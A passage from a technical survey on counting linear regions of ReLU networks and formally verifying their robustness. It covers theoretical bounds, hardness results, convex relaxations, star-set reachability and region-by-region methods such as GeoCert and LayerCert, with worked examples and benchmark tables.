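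Depth can even reduce the maximum number of regions. The same paper proves that, when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, a one-layer network can have more regions than a deeper one with the same number of neurons split equally among its layers. For MNIST, a single layer of 100 neurons can have all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, while two layers of 50 can have at most 54% of them, which is still far too many to check one by one.

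### Folding the input space

The limit for deep networks would be of little interest if no network came near it. A network with one input shows how exponential growth is possible. The function

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. It folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches each half to full length. A second copy of f, applied to the output of the first, does the same in both halves, which produces four straight segments. After ten layers, 20 neurons produce 1,024 segments. A single layer of 20 neurons produces at most 21.

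Guido Montúfar and his co-authors generalized this idea in 2014. Roughly, each layer divides its n neurons among the d inputs and folds each input n/d times. This maps (n/d)ᵈ boxes onto the same box, so any border that later layers create in that box appears in all of the original boxes. Serra and colleagues slightly improved the construction to get (n/d + 1)ᵈ copies per layer. For two layers of 100 neurons on two inputs, it gives 51² × 5,051 = 13,137,651 regions, so the maximum lies between 13.1 and 25.5 million.

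Such networks need carefully chosen weights. Raghu and colleagues remark that there is no evidence that a network trained on data ever resembles one.

### The average over random networks

In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a network has on average if its weights and biases are random. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The weights have a joint probability density.
- The biases also have a density, even if all the weights and the other biases are known.
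- The gradient of every pre-activation has moments bounded by powers of a constant C_grad, so steep slopes are rare.
- The density of the biases of any k neurons is at most C_biasᵏ, so the biases do not cluster tightly around particular values.

Let N be the total number of hidden neurons. For a cube in the input space whose sides exceed some minimum length, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)ᵈ/d! if N is at least d, and 2ᴺ otherwise. T depends only on C_grad and C_bias, and the number of layers does not appear in the formula.

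The reason is easiest to see along a line, where a new region begins whenever some neuron's pre-activation crosses 0. To cross often, the pre-activation must oscillate around one particular level, and a random bias is unlikely to hit that level unless the oscillations are large, which requires steep slopes. Each neuron therefore crosses 0 on average at most C_grad × C_bias times per unit of length, whatever its layer, so the total grows at most in proportion to N. With d inputs, regions have corners where d borders meet, and there are about Nᵈ/d! ways to choose d neurons.

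This limit does not meaningfully restrict the folding network, because its slopes double with every layer and C_grad therefore grows exponentially with depth. Common initialization methods keep the slopes moderate. For layers of equal width, C_grad then depends on the network's size only through the ratio of depth to width, so depth still affects it in deep, narrow networks.

Hanin and Rolnick expect a network with N neurons and d inputs to have about Nᵈ/d! regions across the whole input space, the same as if all the neurons were in one layer. For two layers of 100 neurons on two inputs, that is 20,000, compared with over 13 million for the folding construction. The difference grows with the number of inputs. Adding a seventh layer to a network of the ACAS Xu size, with five inputs and six layers of 50, multiplies the average by (7/6)⁵, or about 2.2, whereas the worst-case limit allows a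 factor of up to 2.4 million. Adding a sixth input to the original network instead multiplies the average by N/(d + 1) = 50. In typical networks, an extra input therefore increases the number of regions much more than an extra layer does.

The theorem is of little use for small balls around images because it does not cover cubes below the minimum size, and for the MNIST network with 100 neurons and 784 inputs it gives only the trivial limit of 2¹⁰⁰.

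### What happens during training

Training changes the weights, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that C_grad and C_bias stay small. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted regions while networks learned to classify MNIST digits. For each network, they counted regions on planes through the origin and two random training images, adding the neurons' borders one by one and splitting every region that a new border crossed. The count started near N²/2, dipped slightly and recovered over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and never grew exponentially.

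They then tried tasks for which more regions should help. One network, with three layers of 32 neurons, was trained to memorize random labels for random points in the plane. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The count rose as the network memorized more points, but only by a small constant factor. When the task became too hard, training failed. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights did not change the count much.

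These experiments are good evidence that ordinary training does not produce folding. However, the MNIST counts cover only lines and planes through a 784-dimensional space, while a ball around an image extends in every direction.

### Counts in trained networks

Serra and colleagues counted all the regions of small MNIST networks over the full range of pixel values. They used a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable a that is 0 or 1. They write the neuron's pre-activation as z = h − g, with h and g at least 0, and add the constraints h ≤ Ma and g ≤ M(1 − a) for a large constant M. If a = 1, then g is 0 and h equals z, and if a = 0, then h is 0. Each combination of values for the variables a that has a solution is a pattern. To avoid counting borders twice, they keep only solutions in which every active neuron has a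 positive output.

The researchers trained ten networks for each way of dividing just 22 neurons between two hidden layers. The counts showed the bottleneck effect expected from the upper bound.

*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) estimates the number of patterns by sampling instead of listing them all. The algorithm picks a few neurons at random and requires the number of active ones among them to be odd (or even), which removes about half of the patterns. It adds such constraints until no pattern is left, which should take about ten for a network with 1,000 patterns. Repeating the whole procedure many times gives a lower bound that holds with 95% probability. The bounds were of a similar order of magnitude to the exact counts. The method was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting on networks with many regions, but exact counting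 could be faster below about 4,000 regions.

The same paper tightens the upper limit by leaving out neurons that are stable, either everywhere or within a region of the previous layer. With 21 neurons in the first layer and 1 in the second, this closed 98.3% of the gap between the earlier limit and the true count. When both layers had at least four neurons, it closed less than 4%. These experiments covered the whole range of images, and leaving out stable neurons should help more within a small ball.

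In 2026, *Hyperlyve* reported much larger region counts for several trained networks over a bounded domain. These counts are shown here next to Nᵈ/d!.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions counted | Nᵈ/d! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 566,048 |
| Stanford Bunny (a 3D shape) | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 18,432 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
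| LunarLander (landing controller) | 8 | 128 | 734 | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| Rejoin (flight controller) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

With two or three inputs, the formula is accurate to within a factor of about two, and the count for the bunny network is above the formula's value. With five or eight inputs, the counts are far below it, probably partly because the formula covers the whole input space, while many borders may lie outside the bounded domain. The comparison does not separate this effect from the effects of training.

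A ball inside one of these domains cannot intersect more regions than the domain does. Any ball within the ACAS Xu domain therefore intersects at most 39,835 regions of that network, although the network's 300 neurons could in principle form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns.

### Why exact counting is hard

The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a logic formula. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP, because counting the solutions also shows whether any exist.

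Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that counting activation patterns is #P-complete even with one hidden layer. The hardness comes from counting the ways to give every edge of a graph a direction without creating a cycle, which is known to be #P-complete. Each node of the graph becomes an input, and each edge becomes a neuron that computes the difference between the inputs of its two nodes. The activation patterns then correspond to the cycle-free ways of directing the edges. For example, a triangle gives the pre-activations x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃. If the first two are positive, the third must be as well, and if neither of the first two is positive, the third cannot be. This excludes two of the eight nominal patterns, and the remaining six correspond to the six orderings of three numbers.

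We don't yet know whether a fast algorithm can approximate the count for one hidden layer. For two or more hidden layers, Stargalla and his co-authors show that even a rough approximation is NP-hard, but only if we count the pieces of the function that the network computes. There can be far fewer pieces than patterns. One of their example networks, with six neurons and two inputs, has seven activation patterns but computes only three different linear functions. Two of the seven patterns occur only on lines or points.

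A network can have far more activation patterns than linear pieces. One proof translates a logic formula with v variables into a network. If the formula has no solution, the network outputs 0 everywhere, which is a single linear function, but its neurons still have at least 4ᵛ activation patterns, or more than a million for ten variables. Deciding whether such a network has more than one linear piece is NP-hard, so a function with few pieces can still be hard to verify.

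### From a count to a running time

If a method checks regions one by one, its running time on a robust network is the number of regions multiplied by the average time per region. If the network is not robust, the method may need to check fewer regions, because it can stop at the first one that contains a violation.

The running time of a bounding method depends much less on the number of patterns. In the three-neuron example, a larger constant in the margin left the patterns unchanged but allowed a single pass of interval bounds to prove robustness. A ball around an image may contain far too many patterns to check one by one and still take almost no time to verify.

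Conversely, a verifier may split on patterns that never occur. In the same example, neuron 1 is active if x₁ + x₂ is above 0 and neuron 2 is active if it is above 1, so no input makes neuron 2 active while neuron 1 is inactive. Suppose a verifier assumes this pattern. If it only restricts each neuron's own range, the second neuron's output can still be anything from 0 to 1, and the bound on the margin stays at −0.6. The result is still inconclusive, even though every neuron now has a fixed state. A linear program that includes both inequalities, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, shows that the case is empty.

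Impossible combinations of neuron states, which no input can produce, can greatly outnumber the real ones. If 20 first-layer neurons have parallel borders, at most 21 of their 1,048,576 combinations occur. In the first layer, a linear program detects every impossible combination, because it represents the pre-activations exactly as functions of the input. In later layers, if some earlier neurons are still undecided, the program has to use a relaxation of their outputs, so it may accept impossible combinations.

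## Why bounds loosen as networks grow deeper and wider

In the three-neuron example, interval bounds give a lower bound of −0.6 on the margin, although its true minimum is 0.4, because they ignore that the neurons share their inputs. Straight-line bounds account for some of this sharing because they are functions of each neuron's pre-activation.

### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between L and U, with L < 0 < U. The graph of its output h = max(0, z) runs from (L, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (U, U). The smallest convex set that contains this graph is the triangle with these three corners:

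h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L).

The triangle relaxation replaces the ReLU with three inequalities. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows anything up to −LU/(U − L), where L and U are the lower and upper limits on z. Widening the limits from −2 and 2 to −4 and 4 doubles this maximum error from 1 to 2. A stable neuron needs no relaxation and adds no error.

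Once triangles replace all the unstable ReLUs, minimizing the margin is a linear program. In the example, the limits are −2 and 2 for neuron 1 and −3 and 1 for neuron 2. The program's minimum is −0.1, at the input (−1, 1). The pre-activation of neuron 2 is −1 there, so its true output is 0, but the upper line allows 0.5. The margin subtracts this output, so the extra 0.5 lowers it from 0.4 to −0.1.

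### Working backwards from the margin

A faster method keeps the upper line but uses only one lower line, h ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. It then works backwards through the network:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable neuron's output with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. Replace a stable active neuron's output with its pre-activation and a stable inactive neuron's output with 0.
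3. Write each pre-activation as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms for each output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only input coordinates are left.

The result is a linear function Ax + b that never exceeds the margin inside the ball. Its minimum over the box around x₀ is Ax₀ + b − ε(|A₁| + … + |A_d|). In the example,

m ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) − 0.25(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂ + 3) + 0.3 = (α − 0.15)x₁ + (α − 0.35)x₂ + 0.1.

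Collecting terms lets the effects of neurons 1 and 2 partly cancel, which interval bounds cannot do. How much they cancel depends on the slope:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | −1.4 |
| Intervals | −0.6 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | −0.4 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.25 | −0.1 |
| Triangle linear program | −0.1 |
| True minimum | 0.4 |

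Any slope from 0.15 to 0.35 does as well here as the full linear program, while a slope of 1 does worse than intervals.

Fast-Lin (Weng et al., 2018) makes the two lines parallel by setting α = U/(U − L), which is 0.5 for neuron 1. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) choose α for each neuron separately, typically 0 or 1 depending on L and U. Salman, Yang and colleagues point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that these two methods give numerically identical bounds. Later verifiers also optimize α during the search.

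Step 2 requires the limits L and U of every neuron, so the verifier first has to run the same backward calculation for each earlier layer. The number of layer-by-layer steps therefore grows with the square of the depth. Weng and colleagues still bounded networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on a single processor core. On their larger networks, the certified radius was usually within about 10% of the radius from methods based on linear programming, and the computation was 33 to 14,000 times faster.

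### How errors build up from layer to layer

The second-layer neuron from the earlier example has pre-activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5, which always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If α is 0 for both first-layer neurons, the linear bounds give the range [−0.5, 2.5], so the verifier treats the second-layer neuron as unstable and relaxes its ReLU to a triangle. At a pre-activation of 0.5, where the true output is also 0.5, this triangle allows an output of up to 0.83. If α is 0.25 for neuron 1, the lower bound rises to 0, so the verifier treats the second-layer neuron as stable active and the error from the triangle disappears.

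Bounds loosen with depth because wide limits in one layer make the triangles larger and leave more neurons unstable, which widens the limits in the next layer.

At any given input, a linear lower bound on a pre-activation falls short of the true value by the sum of the previous layer's errors, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Widening that layer adds more terms to the sum. The neurons' true contributions partly cancel because they have different signs, but the errors all lower the bound.

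In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) calculated how fast interval bounds loosen as networks grow deeper and wider. They define tightness as the width of an output's true range divided by the width of its interval, so 1 is exact and values near 0 are very loose. Their theorems concern deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs. In a network with two weight matrices, the true range depends on |W₂W₁| and the interval on |W₂||W₁|, where the bars denote the absolute value of each entry. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of n products, one per hidden neuron. If the weights are random, the products have random signs and their sum grows only like √n, while the sum of their absolute values, which gives the entry of |W₂||W₁|, grows like n.

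The tightness is therefore about √(π/2n), or 0.125 for 100 hidden neurons and 0.056 for 500. It falls exponentially with more layers. For layers of 100 neurons, it is at most 0.016 with four weight matrices and 0.002 with six, so with six the intervals are at least 500 times too wide. Adding two layers divides this upper limit by eight, whereas quadrupling the width only halves the tightness.

Mao and his co-authors found the same pattern in untrained convolutional ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, but when they trained networks of 3 to 13 layers using interval bounds, tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose. In a separate comparison of training methods on one four-layer architecture, tightness was 0.001 after training on adversarial examples and 0.80 after training with interval bounds.

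These results don't carry over directly to linear bounds. The researchers measured tightness in ReLU networks for balls so small that no neuron changes state. The network is affine on such a ball, so backward linear propagation is exact at any depth. Linear bounds lose precision only at unstable neurons, and these theorems give no rate for that loss.

### The best that single-neuron relaxations can do

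Backward propagation only approximates the triangle relaxation, so its errors might come from that approximation and not from the relaxation itself. Salman and colleagues tested this by solving the relaxation exactly. They first proved that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give tighter bounds, including methods that solve the dual problem (an equivalent maximization problem). They then used linear programs to compute the tightest limits for every neuron, layer by layer, before bounding the margins. By their estimate, a network with 10,000 neurons requires about 100,000 linear programs for ten images, which would take one processor about 11 days. Their experiments took more than 22 processor-years in total on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

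One experiment measured robust error, the share of MNIST test images for which the network is wrong or not robust. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit gave a range for the true robust error. The table shows results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last two columns are upper bounds on the robust error, so lower values are tighter.

| Training | ε | Exact solver | Triangle linear program | Fast linear bounds |
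|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For tight linear bounds | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the best triangle relaxation proved about 10% more of the images robust than the fast method did. But the exact solver proved at least another 27% robust, so most of the error comes from treating neurons separately. For the network trained to have tight bounds, there was little room for improvement.

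In the other experiment, Salman and colleagues used ten images per network. For each image, they searched for the largest radius that the relaxation could certify and the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. The table gives the median gap between the two for the triangle linear program on MNIST, as a percentage of the attack radius. A gap of 50% means the attack radius is twice the certified one.

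| Network | Normal training | Training on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 100 neurons | 46% | 33% |
| 9 layers of 100 neurons | 57% | 64% |
| 9 layers of 500 neurons | 63% | 79% |
| Convolutional, narrowest | 53% | 38% |
| Convolutional, 2 times as wide | 60% | 42% |
| Convolutional, 4 times as wide | 63% | 55% |
| Convolutional, 8 times as wide | 69% | 56% |

The gap grows with depth and width. In untrained convolutional networks, it also rose from 62% to 75% as width quadrupled, so training alone does not explain the trend.

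The gap did not always grow with network size. Doubling the number of convolutional layers raised it from 55% to 79% after normal training, but left it at 36% after training on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the gap for normally trained networks rose from 39% to 52% and then fell to 33% as they became wider. Ten images are a small sample, and part of each gap may come from the attack missing closer adversarial examples. The figures support a general tendency for the gap to grow with network size, but not a formula for that growth.

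### Relaxing several neurons together

In the three-neuron example, one extra inequality is enough to close the gap. The pre-activation of neuron 1 is always 1 higher than that of neuron 2, so its output h₁ is never smaller than h₂. Adding h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0 to the linear program gives

m ≥ 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 = 0.4,

which is the true minimum. Triangles cannot express this inequality because each of them involves only one neuron.

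Multi-neuron relaxations are a systematic way to find such inequalities. Gagandeep Singh and his co-authors introduced k-ReLU in 2019, which jointly constrains the inputs and outputs of up to k unstable neurons in a layer at a time. The tightest possible constraints describe the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the true combinations of inputs and outputs. PRIMA, a verifier from 2022, approximates these hulls so the approach can handle larger networks.

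Relaxing neurons jointly is difficult because the number of constraints grows quickly with the size of the group. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) combine a group's neurons with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. They therefore relax only two or three neurons jointly, all from the same layer, and keep single-neuron bounds for the rest. To choose which neurons to relax jointly, they adapted a rule that verifiers use to decide which neuron to split on.

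They added this method to Marabou, an exact verifier, and tested it on 344 robustness questions about MNIST networks, with a limit of just under four hours per question. The standard version, which uses DeepPoly bounds, solved 202 questions, and the new version solved 301. A third version, which relaxed nearly all neurons in groups, solved only 94, mostly because computing the constraints took too long. They built this third version themselves, so its result does not show how PRIMA would have performed. On one network with other activation functions, the third version solved all 36 questions, while the partial method solved 29.

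Two of the networks used leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope below zero instead of being flat, and differed only in depth. Standard Marabou solved 97 of 100 questions for the network with five layers of 100 neurons, but only 33 for the one with eight layers. With the partial relaxation, it solved 100 for the five-layer network and 98 for the eight-layer one. Since the images and the radius were the same, this suggests that tighter initial bounds can offset much of the difficulty that extra layers add. However, standard Marabou was faster on many easy questions because it did not compute the extra constraints.

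### Limits that no convex relaxation escapes

One might hope to avoid the problem by training or rewriting networks so that single-neuron bounds become exact. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved that this is impossible even for a function as simple as the larger of two numbers. A network can compute it as max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives

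max(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Their theorem says that no finite ReLU network that computes this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. The proof zooms in on a point of the line x = y where every neuron either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. Near this point, a single ReLU plus a linear term can replace the whole network without loosening the triangle bounds, and the calculation above shows that such a network fails.

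Whether some network can represent a function and have exact bounds depends on the number of inputs. Every convex piecewise linear function of one input has a network that represents it and has exact triangle bounds. Relaxing a whole layer jointly extends this to every continuous piecewise linear function of one input.

k-ReLU does not help with the maximum of two numbers, because the network has only one unstable neuron. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that a relaxation which also includes the stable value y gives the exact answer. It can use the inequality ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so that y + ReLU(x − y) is at most 1.

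They also prove that even the tightest joint relaxation of every layer is incomplete. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and first-layer outputs

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The pair (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but whenever both values are positive their sum is at most 1. The true minimum is therefore 1. A convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the function is 0. If we define the margin as this function minus ½, the true margin is at least ½, so the network is robust, but the relaxation cannot give a lower bound above −½. Scaling up the last layer's weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

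Relaxing several layers jointly does not solve the problem either. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, the same paper constructs a network on which the joint relaxation fails, by taking such an example and inserting, between its two halves, layers that pass their input through unchanged. Relaxing all the layers at once would be exact, but finding the convex hull this requires is as hard as the original problem.

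Every network has an equivalent version for which the best layer-by-layer joint relaxation is exact. But building that version requires the exact output range, so this doesn't avoid the work of computing the range.

### What splitting has to add

Splitting reduces a relaxation's error by fixing a neuron's state, which removes that neuron's triangle relaxation. In the three-neuron example, splitting neuron 2 is enough to prove the margin positive, and the slope α for neuron 1 that was worst before the split becomes a good choice. If neuron 2 is inactive, its output is 0, and linear bounds with α = 0 give a margin of at least 0.4. If it is active, its output is x₁ + x₂ − 1, and α = 1 gives a margin of at least 1.4.

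Splitting on neuron 1 is less effective unless the verifier also updates neuron 2's limits. If neuron 1 is active, the old upper line for neuron 2 still leaves the bound at −0.1. However, neuron 1 being active also means that x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, which narrows neuron 2's range from [−3, 1] to [−1, 1]. Recomputing the upper line from this range raises the bound to 0.4.

If the verifier keeps splitting until no neuron is unstable, the linear program in each case is exact, so the search always ends with an answer. Tighter relaxations can end it sooner. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that, with their stopping rules, the best layer-by-layer joint relaxation never needs more cases in the worst splitting order than a single-neuron relaxation, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. But each case takes longer to bound with a tighter relaxation, so Shmuel and Katz use their joint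 relaxation only before the first split and DeepPoly afterwards.

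## Experiments that visit linear regions one by one

A verifier can avoid relaxation errors by visiting every linear region in the ball, because the network is affine on each one. One way is to propagate the ball through the network layer by layer and split it wherever a neuron changes state. Another is to start in the region containing the given input and cross from region to region until the search finds a change of class or has covered the ball.

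### Pushing a set through the network

Pushing a ball through a network exactly requires a way of storing sets that makes two operations cheap: multiplying by a weight matrix and cutting along the border of a neuron. Most programs use star sets, for which Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, write out the formulas. A star consists of a centre c, a matrix V and a polytope P, and it contains all points c + Vα with α in P. At the start, c is 0, V is the identity matrix and P is the ball, so α is simply the input. The algorithm then works as follows:

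1. At each layer, replace c with Wc + b and V with WV. P stays the same.
2. For each neuron in the layer, use linear programs to find the range of its pre-activation z over P.
3. If z is never negative, leave the star as it is. If z is never positive, set the neuron's row in c and V to 0.
4. If z can have either sign, make two copies of the star. Add z ≥ 0 to P in one copy. In the other, add z ≤ 0 and set the neuron's row to 0.
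5. After the last layer, check every star against the property.

In the three-neuron example from the first section, neuron 1 cuts the box along x₁ + x₂ = 0. On the side where this sum is negative, the pre-activation of neuron 2 is at most −1, so no further cut is needed. On the other side, the pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, so neuron 2 cuts again. Neuron 3 is always active. This leaves three stars, one for each pattern that occurs. The impossible pattern never comes up because the linear programs account for earlier cuts.

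P has one variable per input, however wide the layers are, so each linear program has 5 variables for ACAS Xu and 784 for an MNIST image. But each unstable neuron can double the number of stars, and Antal and colleagues note that this number grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

The finished stars together make up the reachable set, which contains exactly the outputs that the network can produce on the ball. They also identify every input in the ball that violates the property. Since α is the input, adding the inequality "margin ≤ 0" to a star's polytope leaves exactly the violating inputs in that region.

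The search order matters if the network is not robust. A breadth-first search takes all the stars through one layer before starting the next, so it produces no outputs until near the end. A depth-first search first takes one star all the way to the output. In a 2020 test of 180 verification problems on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of ten minutes each, breadth-first search solved about 90 and depth-first search about 120. Most of the difference came from networks that violated the property. With further optimizations, the same program solved all 180 within the limit on a laptop.

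nnenum, a verifier by Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, combines this kind of splitting with relaxations. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), it uses star sets with triangles around the unstable ReLUs, three types of zonotopes, and splitting that runs in parallel. A zonotope's range in any direction follows from a simple sum, without a linear program. By the time of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), nnenum also had linear bounds similar to those of DeepPoly and CROWN. If a relaxed set already satisfies the property, there is no need to split it into regions, so nnenum's competition results do not measure enumeration alone.

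### Visiting regions in order of distance

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced GeoCert, which starts at an input x₀ and computes its exact robustness radius, the distance to the nearest point where the class changes. GeoCert relies on neighbouring linear regions always sharing a whole face. Each facet, a face with one dimension fewer than the input space, borders at most two regions, and except for unusual choices of weights, crossing it changes the state of exactly one neuron.

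The algorithm keeps a list of facets, sorted by their distance from x₀. It starts with the facets of the region that contains x₀ and repeatedly removes the nearest one. If this facet lies on the border between two classes, its distance is the robustness radius. Otherwise, the algorithm enters the region on the other side and adds that region's facets to the list. Finding the distance to a facet requires solving one linear program if distance is the largest change in any coordinate, or one quadratic program if it is Euclidean.

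This search finds the nearest change of class. Suppose the nearest change is at distance ρ from x₀. Along the straight line from x₀ to that point, the distance from x₀ only increases, so every facet the line crosses is at most ρ away. The search therefore enters all the regions along the line before it removes any facet farther than ρ. At every step, the distance of the last facet removed is also a proven lower bound on the radius, because the search has already covered everything closer.

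A small network from Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, makes this concrete. Its first layer computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and its second layer has a single neuron that adds them up, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The result is the score of class A, while class B always scores 10. The starting point is (−1, −1.25), which belongs to class B. The network has seven regions, listed here with their distances in the largest coordinate:

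| Active neurons | Inputs | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| none | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 |
| 2 | x₁ ≤ 0, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 2 | x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 1.25 |
| all three | x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 1.625 |
| 1 and 3 | x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 1 | 2.25 |

GeoCert visits the regions in this order. The class changes where ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) = 11, and the nearest such point is (5.625, 5.375). The robustness radius is therefore 6.625.

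### Skipping facets and regions

A region can have as many facets as the network has neurons, so GeoCert tries to avoid most of the programs. Any known misclassified input gives an upper limit on the radius. Neurons that are stable on the ball with this radius cannot provide a facet that matters, so GeoCert can skip them. It also uses a simple formula for the distance from x₀ to the hyperplane a·x = b that contains a facet:

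|b − a·x₀| / (|a₁| + … + |a_d|).

The facet is only part of this hyperplane, so it may be farther away than the hyperplane is. In the example, the facet between the regions "all three" and "1 and 3" is 2 away, but the line that contains it, x₂ = 0, is 1.25 away.

Methods based on fast geometric projections use this formula instead of the convex programs to check whether a given ball is safe. They miss no region in the ball, because the formula never overstates a distance, but they may visit some regions outside it. When the hyperplane containing a class border passes through the ball, they may be unable to tell whether the border itself does, and they then return "unknown". These methods are therefore incomplete, though faster than solving the convex programs.

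GeoCert has to visit every region closer than ρ, so very robust inputs require the most work. To reduce this work, Jordan and colleagues add a second term to each facet's priority. If the margin at a point is g and cannot fall by more than L per unit of distance, the class cannot change within g/L of that point. Facets with large margins then move down the list, and the answer remains exact.

The GeoCert experiments used 128 MNIST images and networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. For a network with hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 neurons, GeoCert took an average of 1.3 seconds per image to find the exact robust radius, measured by the largest change to any pixel. A mixed-integer solver took 0.9 seconds. For a smaller network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, GeoCert took longer, at 4.0 seconds, while the solver took 0.7. A fast bound certified a radius of 0.136 for the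 larger network, where the true average was 0.191. GeoCert also returns the nearest misclassified image. In Euclidean distance, these images were on average 31.6% closer to the originals than those found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard search for adversarial examples.

Neither exact method finished within five minutes per image on a network with three layers of 20 neurons. GeoCert's lower bounds were higher than the solver's on every image, for example 2.25 against 2.0. But the solver only tried radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so some of this advantage comes from the coarse steps.

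### Grouping regions by layer

LayerCert, the method of Lim and colleagues, visits the regions in the same order as GeoCert but uses the fact that each layer subdivides the previous layer's regions. It first computes the distances to the large regions of an early layer, and examines the smaller regions inside a large one only when that large region is next in the order.

In the example above, GeoCert computes nine distances, one for each pair of neighbouring regions. LayerCert starts with the first layer's four regions, which are the quadrants of the plane. It computes the distances to the other three quadrants with three programs, none of which includes an inequality for neuron 3. Neuron 3 then cuts each of these three quadrants into two parts. The part that contains the quadrant's nearest point is at the same distance as the quadrant, so only the other part needs a program, which brings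 the total to six.

Lim and colleagues prove that LayerCert never solves more programs than GeoCert when there are no exact ties in distance. Each program LayerCert solves corresponds to a different GeoCert program and contains the same constraints or a subset of them.

The hierarchy also makes bounds more useful, because LayerCert can discard all the smaller regions within a large region if interval bounds prove that the class cannot change there. Linear bounds from CROWN let the search start farther from the input. The class can only change where the linear lower bound on the margin is at most 0, so the search can begin at the nearest such point.

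Lim and colleagues compared the methods on 12 networks that classify ones and sevens, using 100 images for each network. The search stopped at a radius of 0.3 or after 30 minutes. The table gives the average number of convex programs and the average time per image for seven of the networks.

| Hidden layers | GeoCert | LayerCert | LayerCert with both kinds of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 488 (23 s) | 228 (9 s) | 117 (6 s) |
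| 3 of 20 | 3,298 (212 s) | 1,618 (63 s) | 613 (23 s) |
| 4 of 20 | 275 (26 s) | 112 (6 s) | 67 (3 s) |
| 5 of 20 | 82 (10 s) | 44 (3 s) | 30 (2 s) |
| 2 of 50 | 1,740 (253 s) | 1,620 (112 s) | 378 (24 s) |
| 3 of 50 | 1,567 (410 s) | 3,132 (240 s) | 1,844 (128 s) |
| 4 of 50 | 815 (336 s) | 826 (100 s) | 422 (54 s) |

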